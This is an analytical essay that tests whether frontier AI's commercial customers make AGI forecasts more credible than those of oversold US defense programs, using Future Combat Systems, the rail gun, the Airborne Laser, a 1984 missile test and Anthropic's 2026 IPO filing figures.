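# Does Commercial Success Set Frontier AI Apart from Oversold Defense Programs?

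## The comparison with past defense programs and the commercial reply

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies make these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and some of the companies say they are working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the past few years, people in US national security have argued over how seriously to take the claim that AGI is near. Some doubt it because they have heard similar language about missile shields, airborne lasers and electromagnetic guns, whose backers expected them to change war. Others answer that those programs relied on government money and government tests, whereas private investors fund frontier AI, companies sell it in open markets and more than a billion people use it.

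### What AGI means and why defense officials care

Disagreements about when AGI will arrive are partly disagreements about what the term means. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each chose their own definition in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, but most describe a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, over a general range and with some autonomy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who predicted in 2024 that AGI could arrive by 2027, had in mind technology that can automate complex knowledge work, according to Lawfare. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article, uses a much stricter definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at about zero, but he means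 a single system that exceeds human cognition in all areas. An AI that automated most office work would support Aschenbrenner's prediction without contradicting Lindsay's.

The date matters to defense officials because the first country to build AGI might gain an advantage over its rivals. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), the security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe and reject the argument that a system able to improve itself would quickly pass human ability, and that the country that had it would collect the economic and military rewards and shut its rivals out. They list signs that the idea has taken hold in Washington. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for an AGI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill that would require the Pentagon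 to set up an AGI steering committee.

Beliefs about AGI could affect whether states go to war even if those beliefs are wrong. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI is unlikely to enable a disarming first strike on a nuclear power, since the defender can use decoys and the attacker cannot rehearse. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that a government might attack first merely because it feared a rival was close to such a capability.

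Officials also have to decide what to buy now. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered faster and riskier ways of acquiring frontier technologies. Sullivan (2024), then President Biden's national security adviser, said in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* that some experts he had met expected capabilities to keep growing exponentially and bring a historic shift within the decade. Others expected a plateau, with most of the value coming from patiently applying what already existed. Sullivan concluded that policy had to cover the whole range. Covering it all is expensive, and someone still has to decide how much to spend on each end.

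### The hype comparison

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge how likely a new case is to succeed. A city that wants to know what a tunnel will cost can study its own plans, or it can look up what similar tunnels cost. The hype comparison applies this method to AGI and takes oversold defense technologies as the class. Written out, it runs:

1. Defense technologies have often arrived with promises of a revolution, and many of those promises failed, or came true much later and in a smaller form.
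2. Claims that AGI is near resemble those promises. People with money or influence at stake make them, the capability does not exist yet, and a foreign rival supplies the urgency.
3. When a new claim resembles a class of past claims, the record of the class should set the starting level of trust.
4. So claims that AGI is near deserve little trust until specific evidence raises it.

The conclusion is about how far to believe the forecasters. AGI could still be possible, or even near, if all four statements were true.

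Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of security and technology, provides the fullest recent evidence for premise 1 in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026). He collects claims by officials and contractors about missile defense, rail guns, hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and compares them with the results. A program officer called the US Navy's electromagnetic rail gun a "revolutionary leap", but the Navy cancelled it in 2021 after spending about $500 million over fifteen years. A former secretary of the Air Force thought that a laser carried on a 747 might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip, but the Pentagon mothballed it in 2011. Lin attributes such optimism to psychology, military culture and competition for budgets.

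His cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because he chose technologies that had attracted revolutionary claims and still have some relevance. He also gives examples of successes. Stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons, which the Pentagon developed in the 1970s and 1980s, performed well in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1977 congressional auditors criticized GPS because its users had never formally established a need for it, and today the US military worries about depending on it too much. These successes also had a government buyer, so the buyer alone can't explain the failures.

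Premise 3 is meant to prevent the planning fallacy, which Lin describes as the tendency to ignore the lessons of earlier, similar efforts and focus on what is different this time. Anyone who answers the hype comparison by listing differences between AI and rail guns risks this error. A difference should count only if it bears on why the old promises failed.

Few writers make exactly this comparison. Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn come close in *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They begin with a ten-year, $1 billion machine intelligence program that the US military launched in 1983, whose failure helped to bring on a long retreat from AI funding, and they warn of another "hype cycle". But they call AI transformative and fear that disappointment will lead the United States to squander it. Lindsay is closer to the skeptical conclusion, though he argues largely from the motives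 of the companies and agencies that gain from talk of AGI. In their 2025 essay, Horowitz and Kahn doubt that AGI is imminent, but they compare AI with electricity and the combustion engine, which took decades to spread and rewarded many countries and firms. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written of a "singularity delusion", stresses the difficulty of putting a model to use in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*. The choice of comparison therefore matters a good deal, because an AGI forecast that looks like salesmanship when AI is compared with rail guns looks more like impatience when it is compared with electricity.

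### Lin's reason for treating AI separately

Lin leaves AI off his list of oversold weapons and discusses it separately, as a "qualitatively different kind of technology". He distinguishes artifactual technologies from architectural ones. Artifactual technologies, such as rail guns, lasers, hypersonic missiles and missile defense, provide a raw physical capability, and their hardware sets a ceiling on performance, such as a maximum range. Architectural technologies organize things that already exist. The assembly line transformed industry by synchronizing production, without new machines, and the shipping container is a plain steel box that let ships, cranes and trucks work together. Lin places AI in this group because it can help wherever better information helps. Architectural technologies are limited mainly by imagination rather than by physics and production, so change can be cheaper,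 faster and more radical, at least in principle.

Lin takes part of this framing from the people he is studying, defense-technology entrepreneurs whose newer firms sell software-centered systems to the Pentagon. He reports, without endorsing it, their view that AI has a stronger claim to revolutionary importance than any single weapon. He adds that most military systems mix the two kinds, and that economic, cognitive and organizational realities limit software even where physics does not. Because AI is so broad, he wants it judged case by case. One success he cites is an Air Force system that predicts component failures across more than 3,000 aircraft. One failure is an experimental targeting algorithm that its developers had trained on a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When shown several missiles from nearly overhead, it worked about 25 percent of the time and assigned 90 percent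 confidence to its wrong answers.

Lin's distinction gives a reason to question premise 2 that doesn't depend on markets. The rail gun ran into barrel wear and a shortage of electrical power aboard ships, and software doesn't have physical problems like barrel wear. But the distinction adds little credibility to AGI forecasts, since the working systems he describes are narrow tools. Lin mentions private money only as part of the entrepreneurs' pitch. They invest their own capital, whereas older contractors had contracts that reimbursed their costs and added a fee. Lin remarks that the entrepreneurs' confidence comes from their business model and design philosophy "rather than an established track record".

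### The commercial-origin reply

Defenders of the commercial-origin reply also reject premise 2, citing the market. They make three separate claims, about who pays for frontier AI, who judges it and who tests it. No well-known author seems to have combined all three into one argument against the hype comparison. The claims appear in speeches and articles that had other purposes.

The best documented difference is who pays. In his 2024 speech, Sullivan said that many technological leaps of the past 80 years, from nuclear physics to the Internet, came out of public research, funding and procurement, while the private sector had driven much of AI's progress over the last decade. He repeated the point to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) three days before leaving office. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he called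 AI the first technology with such profound security uses "that the government really had very little to do with". According to the Marketing AI Institute, Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, draws the same contrast with the microprocessor, GPS and space technology. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* extends the contrast from money to planning, arguing that the government scheduled and coordinated the Manhattan and Apollo projects, but nobody does so for AGI.

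Sullivan raised private leadership as a difficulty for the government, and in the same speech he called the uncertainty about AI's path unprecedented. Neither he nor the other speakers were defending AGI forecasts. Defenders of the reply have to add the inference that because investors pay for AI, its makers' claims deserve more trust.

Customers of a frontier AI company can cancel or move to a competitor, so their spending is some evidence that the product is worth its price. A single-buyer program, whose development and purchase depend on one government customer, has no other sales to provide that evidence. City AM's *Why the AI boom can't be compared to the dotcom bubble* bases its argument on this kind of commercial demand, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic each generate more than $20 billion a year in recurring revenue, but it compares AI with the telecom companies of the 1990s, not with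 weapons. In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, Maxwell Tabarrok observes that governments are only customers, and often not the largest ones, for steel, electricity, computing and most other technologies with military uses. He expects much the same of AI.

The argument about who does the testing has the least published support. Military trials are often closed, and secrecy can keep the results from outsiders, whereas anyone can try a chatbot and publish its mistakes. City AM reports that ChatGPT reached around one billion monthly users within four years, but it cites the figure as a sign of adoption, which leaves open whether so much use amounts to a test.

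Any of the three claims could be true even if the others were false. Lin's entrepreneurs spend private capital and then sell to the Pentagon, so the development is privately funded but a single customer still judges the result. The government paid for GPS, and the public came to use it. Many people test a free chatbot without ever having paid for it, so their loyalty is little evidence of what it is worth.

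Each claim must also bear on a cause of the old hype. Otherwise it is only the kind of difference that the planning fallacy tempts people to cite. A founder raising capital has much the same reason to exaggerate as a program manager who wants a budget, so private money supports the reply only if investors check forecasts better than the government did, or stop paying sooner. Customers who can leave will punish exaggeration about the product they use, but if they are buying help with code or email, they have no occasion to punish a wrong forecast of AGI. Public use exposes the failures that ordinary users run into. Operational testing, in which a system's intended users try it under realistic conditions against an opponent who fights back, can expose others. Lin describes a squad of Marines who got past a military recognition system trained on human movement by hiding under cardboard boxes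 and turning somersaults, which users who wanted the system to work might never have tried.

### Two rival answers

Some critics reply that private markets inflate claims too, because founders, investors and suppliers all gain when others believe AGI is close. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats AGI as a metaphor that shapes expectations well beyond its technical feasibility. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said in Breaking Defense's *For defense AI, bubble, bubble, toil and … bargains?* that "the bubble is real", though Michael Groen, his successor at the center, disagreed.

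Other critics accept that the sales are good evidence of the products' usefulness but say they show little about AGI, since people pay for help with particular tasks. Horowitz and Kahn take a similar view, urging Washington to adopt today's AI quickly without staking policy on AGI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, call it "seductive but misguided" to treat AGI as a milestone at all.

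## How one government buyer can sustain an oversold program

The argument that frontier AI is different because of its commercial origin works only if government buying helped cause the earlier disappointments. If rail guns and airborne lasers failed simply because they were hard to build, private funding is no reason to trust AI forecasts more. Defense procurement gives programs several ways to survive bad evidence, but how much harm these did varies considerably between programs.

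### How a program outlasts the evidence

A company that invents a kitchen appliance pays to develop it and recovers the money through sales. Defense contractors seldom work this way, because a missile interceptor is likely to have only one customer, and few firms would bet billions of dollars that the customer won't change its mind. So the government pays for development, often by covering the contractor's costs plus a fee. This moves the risk of unexpected problems from the company to the taxpayer. It can be a reasonable way to buy something nobody has built before, but it also gives the contractor years of income before anyone knows whether the weapon works.

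Economists treat this as an agency problem, in which one party hires another that knows more about the job and has different interests. The contractor usually knows better than the Pentagon how difficult the work is. It also bears little of the loss if the work goes badly, so it has less reason to warn the Pentagon early.

The government's own program manager has reason not to report problems candidly. Lin writes that a manager's main concern is the program's survival, since a program that ends early can never prove its worth. Other programs want the same money and could use a candid list of problems to argue for it. The manager's reports therefore tend to be at least cautiously hopeful. A manager who can influence the cost estimate also has a motive to lower it, because a low estimate may be the only way to fit a program into a tight budget.

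Lin uses the term "strategic misrepresentation" for deliberately distorting a forecast to win approval or money. Founders can do this to investors too. Outsiders can rarely tell it from sincere error. A manager may have a coherent story in which every failed test was an anomaly, and the effect on the budget is the same whether or not the manager believes it.

Contractors, their employees, and the politicians who represent them all want the work to continue. Lin gives the example of a politician who is optimistic about a technology that would bring jobs to the home district. Only the Pentagon and Congress can refuse to buy an experimental weapon, so as long as they keep paying for it, there are no lost sales to cast doubt on the program's claims.

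Tests could supply the missing evidence, but the people who run them often depend on the people who build the weapon. The General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programs for Congress. GAO (1984) noted that the Pentagon's joint test program relied on weapons developers and the armed services for expertise, planning and money, and listed this dependence as a possible problem. The public version of the report omits classified material. In another report, GAO described a Navy office that developed both electronic warfare equipment and the equipment for testing it. Such an office might have to choose between delaying a missile and delaying the simulator that would show how well the missile worked.

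### Why sincere people overestimate new weapons

Incentives explain why a manager might hide bad news, but Lin also describes reasons why the manager might not notice it. Programs don't start without some encouraging result, so the first evidence is usually good, and people who dislike uncertainty tend to settle on a first impression and resist later corrections. They also accept welcome evidence if it is plausible, but accept unwelcome evidence only when they have to. Someone giving a briefing on a new interceptor may dwell on the targets it has hit and skip the decoys it hasn't been tested against.

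Military culture adds to this. Many Americans credit radar and the atomic bomb with winning the Second World War, although historians dispute how much either contributed. American officers also learn a "can-do" ethos of putting the mission first and refusing to accept defeat. This is valuable in combat, but it can make an engineer's doubts sound like defeatism. In the 1980s General James Abrahamson directed the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, and declared that "we can do just about anything, technically". Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger argued that the goal was so desirable that the country would solve whatever problems arose. By 1993 the initiative had cost more than $30 billion, according to GAO, and Lin writes that it never led to the deployment of a single defensive weapon.

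The organizational causes come from rivalry between the armed services, which compete for budgets and missions, especially when money is short. Lin repeats a joke that the Navy's adversary may be Russia or China but its true enemy is the Air Force. A service that admits its new weapon is in trouble may lose the money to another service, so everyone from the program manager up has a reason to stay hopeful.

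Even a weapon that works can disappoint if its backers forget that an opponent will respond. In the early 1970s the United States deployed missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at separate targets, and officials expected the lead to last for a generation. The Soviet Union soon built its own, on heavier missiles that could carry more warheads. Customers free to refuse a product that failed would not have prevented this mistake, because the American missiles did what their makers had promised. Most of the psychological causes on Lin's list would operate just as well in a private company.

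### Future Combat Systems

The US Army's Future Combat Systems program combined nearly all these pressures. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army commissioned after the program ended, describes it as the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had ever planned. In the early 2000s the Army set out to develop 18 vehicles, drones, ground robots, sensors and weapons at once, connect them through a wireless network, and build new brigades around them. The manned vehicles were to weigh less than 20 tons so that a C-130 transport plane could carry them. Vehicles that light can't have heavy armor, so the Army expected crews to survive by locating the enemy and striking first, under the slogan "see first, decide first, act first".

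Transport specialists warned about the vehicles' weight several times before the program entered full development in May 2003. In June 2002 military transport engineers reported that a C-130 carrying 19 tons (38,000 pounds) would lose much of its range in hot weather or at high altitude. They estimated that it could carry at most 17 tons for an assault landing with added armor and reserve fuel. In August they advised the Army to plan for vehicles to become 25 percent heavier over their lifetimes, as earlier ones had tended to do. If a 19-ton vehicle gained even half that much weight, a C-130 could carry it only 30 nautical miles in ideal conditions. In September the program's lead contractor recommended a limit of either 13.7 or 15.2 tons, depending on how far away the nearest fuel was.

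The Army chose a vehicle weight of 19 tons. In April 2003 the transport engineers pointed out that the contractors' own estimates started at 22.5 tons even with the vehicles partly disassembled, which was too heavy for a C-130.

RAND found that the Army circulated draft requirements widely for comment, but that the office responsible for them often answered objections by restating the passage in question. In 2005, reviewers from the Defense Intelligence Agency objected to the assumption that sensors able to find tanks would also find insurgents hiding among civilians. They called the program's need for detailed, real-time intelligence "insatiable and unrealistic". The office replied that the review covered only the program's key performance measures.

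Haste made matters worse. The Army's drafters wrote more than 550 requirements in about four months of 2002, and senior boards approved them before anyone had thoroughly analyzed whether most were technically feasible. By then Army leaders had also made bold promises to Congress and the public, such as deployment within 96 hours. Officials told RAND that this "propaganda campaign" had gone far beyond what the program could deliver and made its promises hard to take back.

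The Army had too few engineers to manage so much at once, so it hired Boeing and its partner SAIC to integrate the whole system. By 2005 the contractors had more than 5,000 people on the program, while the government's program office had about 870 at its largest, some of them also contractors. Government and contractor officials led the working teams jointly. In principle a government official who disagreed could appeal to a higher level, but the officials RAND interviewed agreed that this was rare, and one who worked on the manned vehicles felt he had "zero authority" to challenge his counterpart. Managers on both sides valued harmony and a positive attitude, which discouraged people from reporting problems. The contract tied part of the contractors' fee to performance, but this did little to help, because the government was so involved in the work that the contractors could always blame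 a shortfall on something the government had done.

The program also gained allies because it was so big. Managers elsewhere in the Army had to show a connection to Future Combat Systems to keep their own funding, and at times more than one hundred programs were listed as related. Two of them were developing the radios and communications network that everything else depended on. For several years, the managers of those two programs restricted their engineers from talking to colleagues on Future Combat Systems, for fear that news of technical difficulties would spread.

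The cost estimates fit the pattern Lin describes. In April 2003 independent analysts in the Defense Secretary's office estimated that development would cost $24.8 billion, but a month later the Pentagon approved the program with a development budget of $18.1 billion. By 2006 the program's own estimate had risen to $26.4 billion and the independent one to between $32 billion and $44 billion, all in 2003 dollars. Some of the increase came from decisions to add equipment and stretch the schedule, and RAND stresses how uncertain any estimate was for something so new, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone lied. But the Pentagon had a higher estimate available when it made its decision. In 2007 the Army cut the number of systems from 18 to 14, yet the estimated total cost fell only from $120.2 billion to $113.2 billion.

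Congress reduced the program's funding for several years, which helped force the 2007 cuts, and it pressed the Army into a stricter type of contract. But it also gave the program's mobile cannon special protection, with instructions to field it by 2010.

In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced the end of the vehicle program, and the Pentagon formally cancelled Future Combat Systems in June. Gates said that vehicles that relied on information instead of armor did not reflect what the Army had learned in close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. Those two wars, rather than the procurement system, produced the most persuasive evidence against the vehicles. Gates also said that the plan had no role for the mine-resistant trucks on which the Pentagon had recently spent $25 billion, and he criticized the contractors' fees. Lin puts spending on the program at $19 billion or more, while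 RAND reports estimates of around $14 billion at the time of cancellation. RAND concludes that the Army's intent was largely correct and that the execution faced too many challenges, but its own evidence about the C-130 suggests that at least one central requirement was wrong from the start.

### The rail gun and the Airborne Laser

The Navy's rail gun was a smaller and simpler disappointment. It used electricity instead of an explosive charge to fire a projectile at several times the speed of sound, and its backers expected it to reach targets more than 200 nautical miles away. A vice president of BAE Systems, a defense contractor, said it could "revolutionize naval warfare". Early tests went well, and the gun fired projectiles at about the promised speed. But its barrel wore down, ships were short of power, and it used so much electricity that it fired slowly. Lin reports that when the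 Navy gave up in 2021, it moved money and attention to hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons, both on his list of oversold technologies.

The Airborne Laser failed for a different reason. The Pentagon wanted a chemical laser of about one megawatt, carried on a 747, to destroy ballistic missiles in the first minutes of flight, while their engines were still burning. Gates explained in 2011 that a fleet of these planes would have had to circle slowly inside enemy airspace, waiting for a launch, to be close enough. His objection was to how the Air Force would have to use the laser, so officials could have raised it before anyone built one.

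### The dispute over a 1984 missile test

The Army's Homing Overlay Experiment shows how little outsiders may learn from a closed test. Earlier interceptors had carried nuclear warheads because they could not hit a missile precisely. The Army wanted to show that an interceptor could use an infrared sensor to find a warhead above the atmosphere, then destroy it by collision. The first three attempts failed. On June 10, 1984, the fourth interceptor hit its target over the Pacific at a combined speed of more than four miles per second, according to The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an article from the Army's missile defense command.

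Nine years later the New York Times quoted former Reagan administration officials as saying the Pentagon had rigged the test to deceive the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* relayed the story, including one scientist's remark that the hit "looked beautiful, so Congress didn't ask questions". The most specific allegation was that the target carried a radio beacon that guided the interceptor, which carried a receiver. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* objected that the sources were anonymous and that officials who knew the tests firmly denied the allegations. Army officials told Aviation Week (1993) that they had rigged nothing but admitted people could misinterpret some of their actions. The Independent reported that Weinberger also denied the charge. Les Aspin, the Defense Secretary in 1993, ordered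 an investigation.

GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the collision was real and that the interceptor's own infrared sensor had guided it. The target carried a beacon to help ground crews track it for safety, but the interceptor had no receiver. The report also found that the Pentagon had prepared to mislead the Soviet Union in the first two tests by making a near miss look like a hit. The plan did not affect either result, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third test. For the fourth, engineers made the target easier for the infrared sensor to see, which GAO considered reasonable because nobody was sure how well the sensor would perform. The Pentagon had told Congress about neither the deception plan nor the easier target. The Army's 2007 article also mentions neither, though it celebrates the finding that the beacon did not rig the test.

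An easy target is acceptable in an experiment that tests whether a sensor can guide an interceptor at all. But hitting one is weaker evidence that the interceptor could stop a real attack, and a member of Congress who didn't know the target had been made easier couldn't take that into account. The report of a hit was therefore accurate but could be misread. Investigators with access to government records established this only after ten years and an accusation that was partly wrong.

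### What auditors, Congress and scientists exposed

Government programs do receive some scrutiny. Apart from that investigation, auditors repeatedly challenged missile defense while it was under way. The organization in charge of the Strategic Defense Initiative had claimed five successes in seven flight tests, but GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* found that it had inaccurately described some of the results in four of the tests. For example, officials said that one test had proved the effectiveness of a shroud protecting the window in front of the missile's sensor, but GAO found that it had not. GAO also warned Congress about Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to put a large number of small interceptors in orbit. The favorable estimates of its performance came from immature computer simulations, which assumed that the government could build a system that worked as planned. In 1993 the Pentagon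 demoted Brilliant Pebbles to a research program and cut its funding.

Scientists outside the government raised similar questions. In the early 2000s the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, criticized the tests of a newer system meant to intercept long-range missiles in mid-flight. The system had to tell real warheads from decoys, but the group explained that the defense received a file of the characteristics to expect from each object, which a real enemy would be very unlikely to supply. In another analysis, the group called for more realistic decoys and for tests in which the defenders did not know all the conditions beforehand. The group could interpret the evidence but depended on government auditors to get it. Its most detailed public information on how the system sorted warheads from decoys came from two GAO reports.

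The government also isn't always a single buyer. The missile defense organization had put more than $1.2 billion into ground-based lasers by 1993, when it handed one type, the free-electron laser, to the Army. The Army gave it no money for the following year, according to GAO. That resembles a lost sale, since the Army would have had to take the money from its own priorities. But another office had paid for the early work, and it is easier to turn down another office's project than to give up one's own.

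Bad news about these programs did reach people who could act on it, but often late, and it could lead to smaller budgets or a new schedule without ending the program. Auditors and legislators criticized Future Combat Systems for years before Gates intervened, and GAO found that the Defense Secretary's office did not oversee the program adequately until late in its life.

### GPS and the value of patience

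A buyer that ignores early doubts will sometimes be right. When the Pentagon was developing the Global Positioning System in the 1970s, skeptics questioned whether it was feasible and whether anyone needed it. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, a portable receiver still weighed eight kilograms and was awkward to use. GPS is now part of nearly every vehicle and weapon the US military relies on to move or strike.

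In 1977, the auditors objected that GPS's customers hadn't asked for it, much as commercial investors might have. If the Pentagon had treated weak early demand as decisive, it might have abandoned one of its most successful technologies. A single buyer can keep funding a program while its users learn what it is for, and GPS and Future Combat Systems both had that protection. A government's continued funding of a doubted program is therefore weak evidence of whether the doubters are right.

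### Which failures the buyer caused

Having a single buyer explains almost nothing about why the rail gun failed. A private company would have faced the same worn barrels and the same shortage of electricity. It might have given up sooner, but the Navy spent $500 million over fifteen years, or about $33 million a year, which isn't much for research on a weapon that could have changed naval gunnery. The problem was the promises that officials and contractors made about the weapon.

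The buyer played a larger part in sustaining the Airborne Laser. A customer who had to put crews aboard a slow, vulnerable airliner would have had good reason to ask early whether it could survive near an enemy's launch sites. The Pentagon could have asked this too, but when the government is the only buyer, a bad plan for using the product can last until someone inside the government rejects it.

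The two causes are harder to separate in Future Combat Systems. The technology had limits that no form of contract could have removed. A C-130 could not carry a well-armored vehicle over a useful distance, and no sensor then available could reliably pick out insurgents in a crowd. The Army chose to go ahead despite the warnings. Some of its reasons, such as haste, optimism and reluctance to report problems, are also found in private firms. Others depended on the Army being the only buyer. It set the requirements and answered criticism of them, it paid the contractors while the design was unfinished, and its other programs had to be tied to this one to stay funded. A manufacturer with many independent customers would have found it harder to keep all of them committed to the same mistake.

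Missile defense was difficult because decoys can be cheap and warheads are hard to recognize, whoever pays for the work. Secrecy explains the shortage of public evidence better than the number of buyers does. If ten allied governments had bought the same interceptor, they would still have wanted to hide its weaknesses from an enemy, and citizens would have had much the same trouble judging the tests. A commercial product with many buyers could be just as hard to judge if the seller kept its evaluations private.

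On this record, the single buyer better explains why disappointment came late and cost so much than why the technologies fell short. Someone who cites frontier AI's commercial origin can fairly argue that paying customers and investors might stop a bad program sooner, but not that they would have made the rail gun work.

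## The case that paying customers set frontier AI apart

The Army was the only customer for Future Combat Systems throughout the program's six years of full development. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has about 40 million customers, and any of them can stop paying without anyone else's permission. Defenders of the commercial-origin reply can argue that this separates frontier AI from oversold defense programs. If the product didn't work, customers would leave and sales would fall, but sales have grown at a rate with few precedents.

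### How customers catch a product that doesn't work

The argument holds only if many buyers judge the product separately, pay for it from their own budgets, can compare it with rival products, and are free to stop buying it. Each condition addresses a weakness of single-buyer programs.

Many customers who judge a product separately are harder to mislead than one. Suppose a misleading demonstration fools one buyer in five. If the government is the only buyer, the seller has a one-in-five chance of winning the whole market and perhaps keeping it for years. If there are ten thousand buyers, about two thousand will be fooled, and the other eight thousand can tell them what is wrong. In Future Combat Systems, one office both wrote the requirements and answered objections to them. But a large number of buyers helps only if they make up their own minds, since ten thousand companies that copy one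 another may hold only a handful of separate opinions.

A buyer who pays from its own budget has to give up something else, so it has a reason to ask whether the product is worth the money. The Army, for example, provided no money for the free-electron laser once any funding would have had to come from its own budget. An AI company is also paid later than a defense contractor, because it has to train a model with investors' money or its own before it can charge customers for using it.

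Rival products make it easier for buyers to judge what they are getting. The Navy had no second rail gun to compare with the first, so it depended on people inside the program to say whether a disappointing test was normal. A programmer can give the same faulty code to Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini and see which one repairs it, without understanding how the models work or trusting what their makers say about them. AI buyers therefore have less of the agency problem that the Pentagon has with its contractors.

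Because customers can leave, bad news reaches the seller even if nobody inside the company wants to report it. If customers stop using an AI model, revenue falls within weeks, whereas a program manager can satisfy Congress with explanations for years. The seller also cannot easily tie its customers to one another, as the Army tied other programs to Future Combat Systems.

Paying customers are the best evidence that a product works when they use it often and can check the results. Much of what businesses now buy from AI companies is help with coding, where they can check at least some of the results and find out fairly soon whether the software runs. A missile interceptor is more like a fire extinguisher, which could be empty and still satisfy thousands of buyers for years until there was a fire.

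If the argument succeeds, it undermines one part of the hype comparison, the claim that AI's promised capabilities don't exist yet, just as the old weapons' didn't. Some of AI's do exist, and customers have tried them. The argument leaves open whether that should make anyone more confident about AGI.

### Anthropic's revenue and customers

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first describe its business and finances to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors can sue it over material misstatements. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. The company added its third-quarter results a week later and went public in November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). As a result, outsiders know more about who pays Anthropic than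 Congress knew about the target in the 1984 missile test.

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing (Parekh, 2026). Revenue reached $4.6 billion in 2025. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The table gives the quarterly figures, some calculated by subtracting one reported total from another.

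| Quarter | Revenue ($ billions) | Growth from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 47% |

Large businesses provide most of this money. Anthropic has 11,900 customers that each bring in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, adds that nearly 2,000 pay at least $1 million and 250 pay at least $10 million. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the amended filing, the large customers provided $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue, over the twelve months to September. The remaining 26 percent came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an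 average of about $230, close to the price of a $20 monthly subscription for a year.

No customer accounted for more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. The five largest together accounted for about 25 percent, and by the third quarter their share had fallen to 21 percent. Losing several of them at once would still hurt. But if the largest had left, Anthropic would have kept at least nine-tenths of its revenue, whereas the rail gun program ended when the Navy gave up on it.

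Other figures in the filing make the buyers look less independent. Fried reports that nearly half of first-half revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in Anthropic and compete with it. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon still makes its own choice, but these three companies influence how easily many customers can buy it. Another 5 to 7 percent of revenue came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's rules. Some outside experts believe many of these customers were querying Claude on a huge scale to train their own models. If so, they presumably valued its answers, but they aren't the ordinary buyers the argument is about.

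### Whether customers can leave, and whether they do

Most of Anthropic's customers can leave easily. The Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many contracts let customers cut their usage or end the agreement with little or no notice. Roughly 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. These customers can pay less without canceling, because their bills fall when their employees use Claude less.

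Anthropic is trying to change this by offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they can't cancel. As more businesses accept, its revenue will become a weaker measure of whether they are still satisfied. So far the effect is small. According to Sacra, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases at the end of September, less than the company earned in the previous three months.

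Anthropic doesn't seem to be winning customers by charging less than it costs to serve them. According to Kahn, serving customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, though it spent a further $9.7 billion on computing to develop future models.

The best single measure of whether customers stay is net revenue retention. It is the amount a company's customers from a year ago pay now, divided by what they paid then, with customers who have left counted as zero. If ten customers paid $1 each last year, and this year two have left and the other eight pay $1.50, the total has risen from $10 to $12 and retention is 120 percent. Anthropic's figure was about 900 percent, according to Sacra, so its existing customers as a group were paying about nine times as much as a year earlier. In June 2026, the investment-data company PitchBook (2026) had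 estimated 140 percent, with an upper bound of 170 percent.

The retention figure supports the reply more strongly than the number of customers does, because a company that has used Claude for a year knows what it is buying, while one that has never used it can be misled by a demonstration. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. If the retention figure covers the same period and all its customers, most of that growth came from customers who already knew the product. The figure is flattering in one respect, since a company that spent a few thousand dollars on a trial and then adopted Claude properly could easily multiply its spending by nine. But that company tried Claude before adopting it, whereas the Army made several of its most important decisions about Future Combat Systems before there was anything to try.

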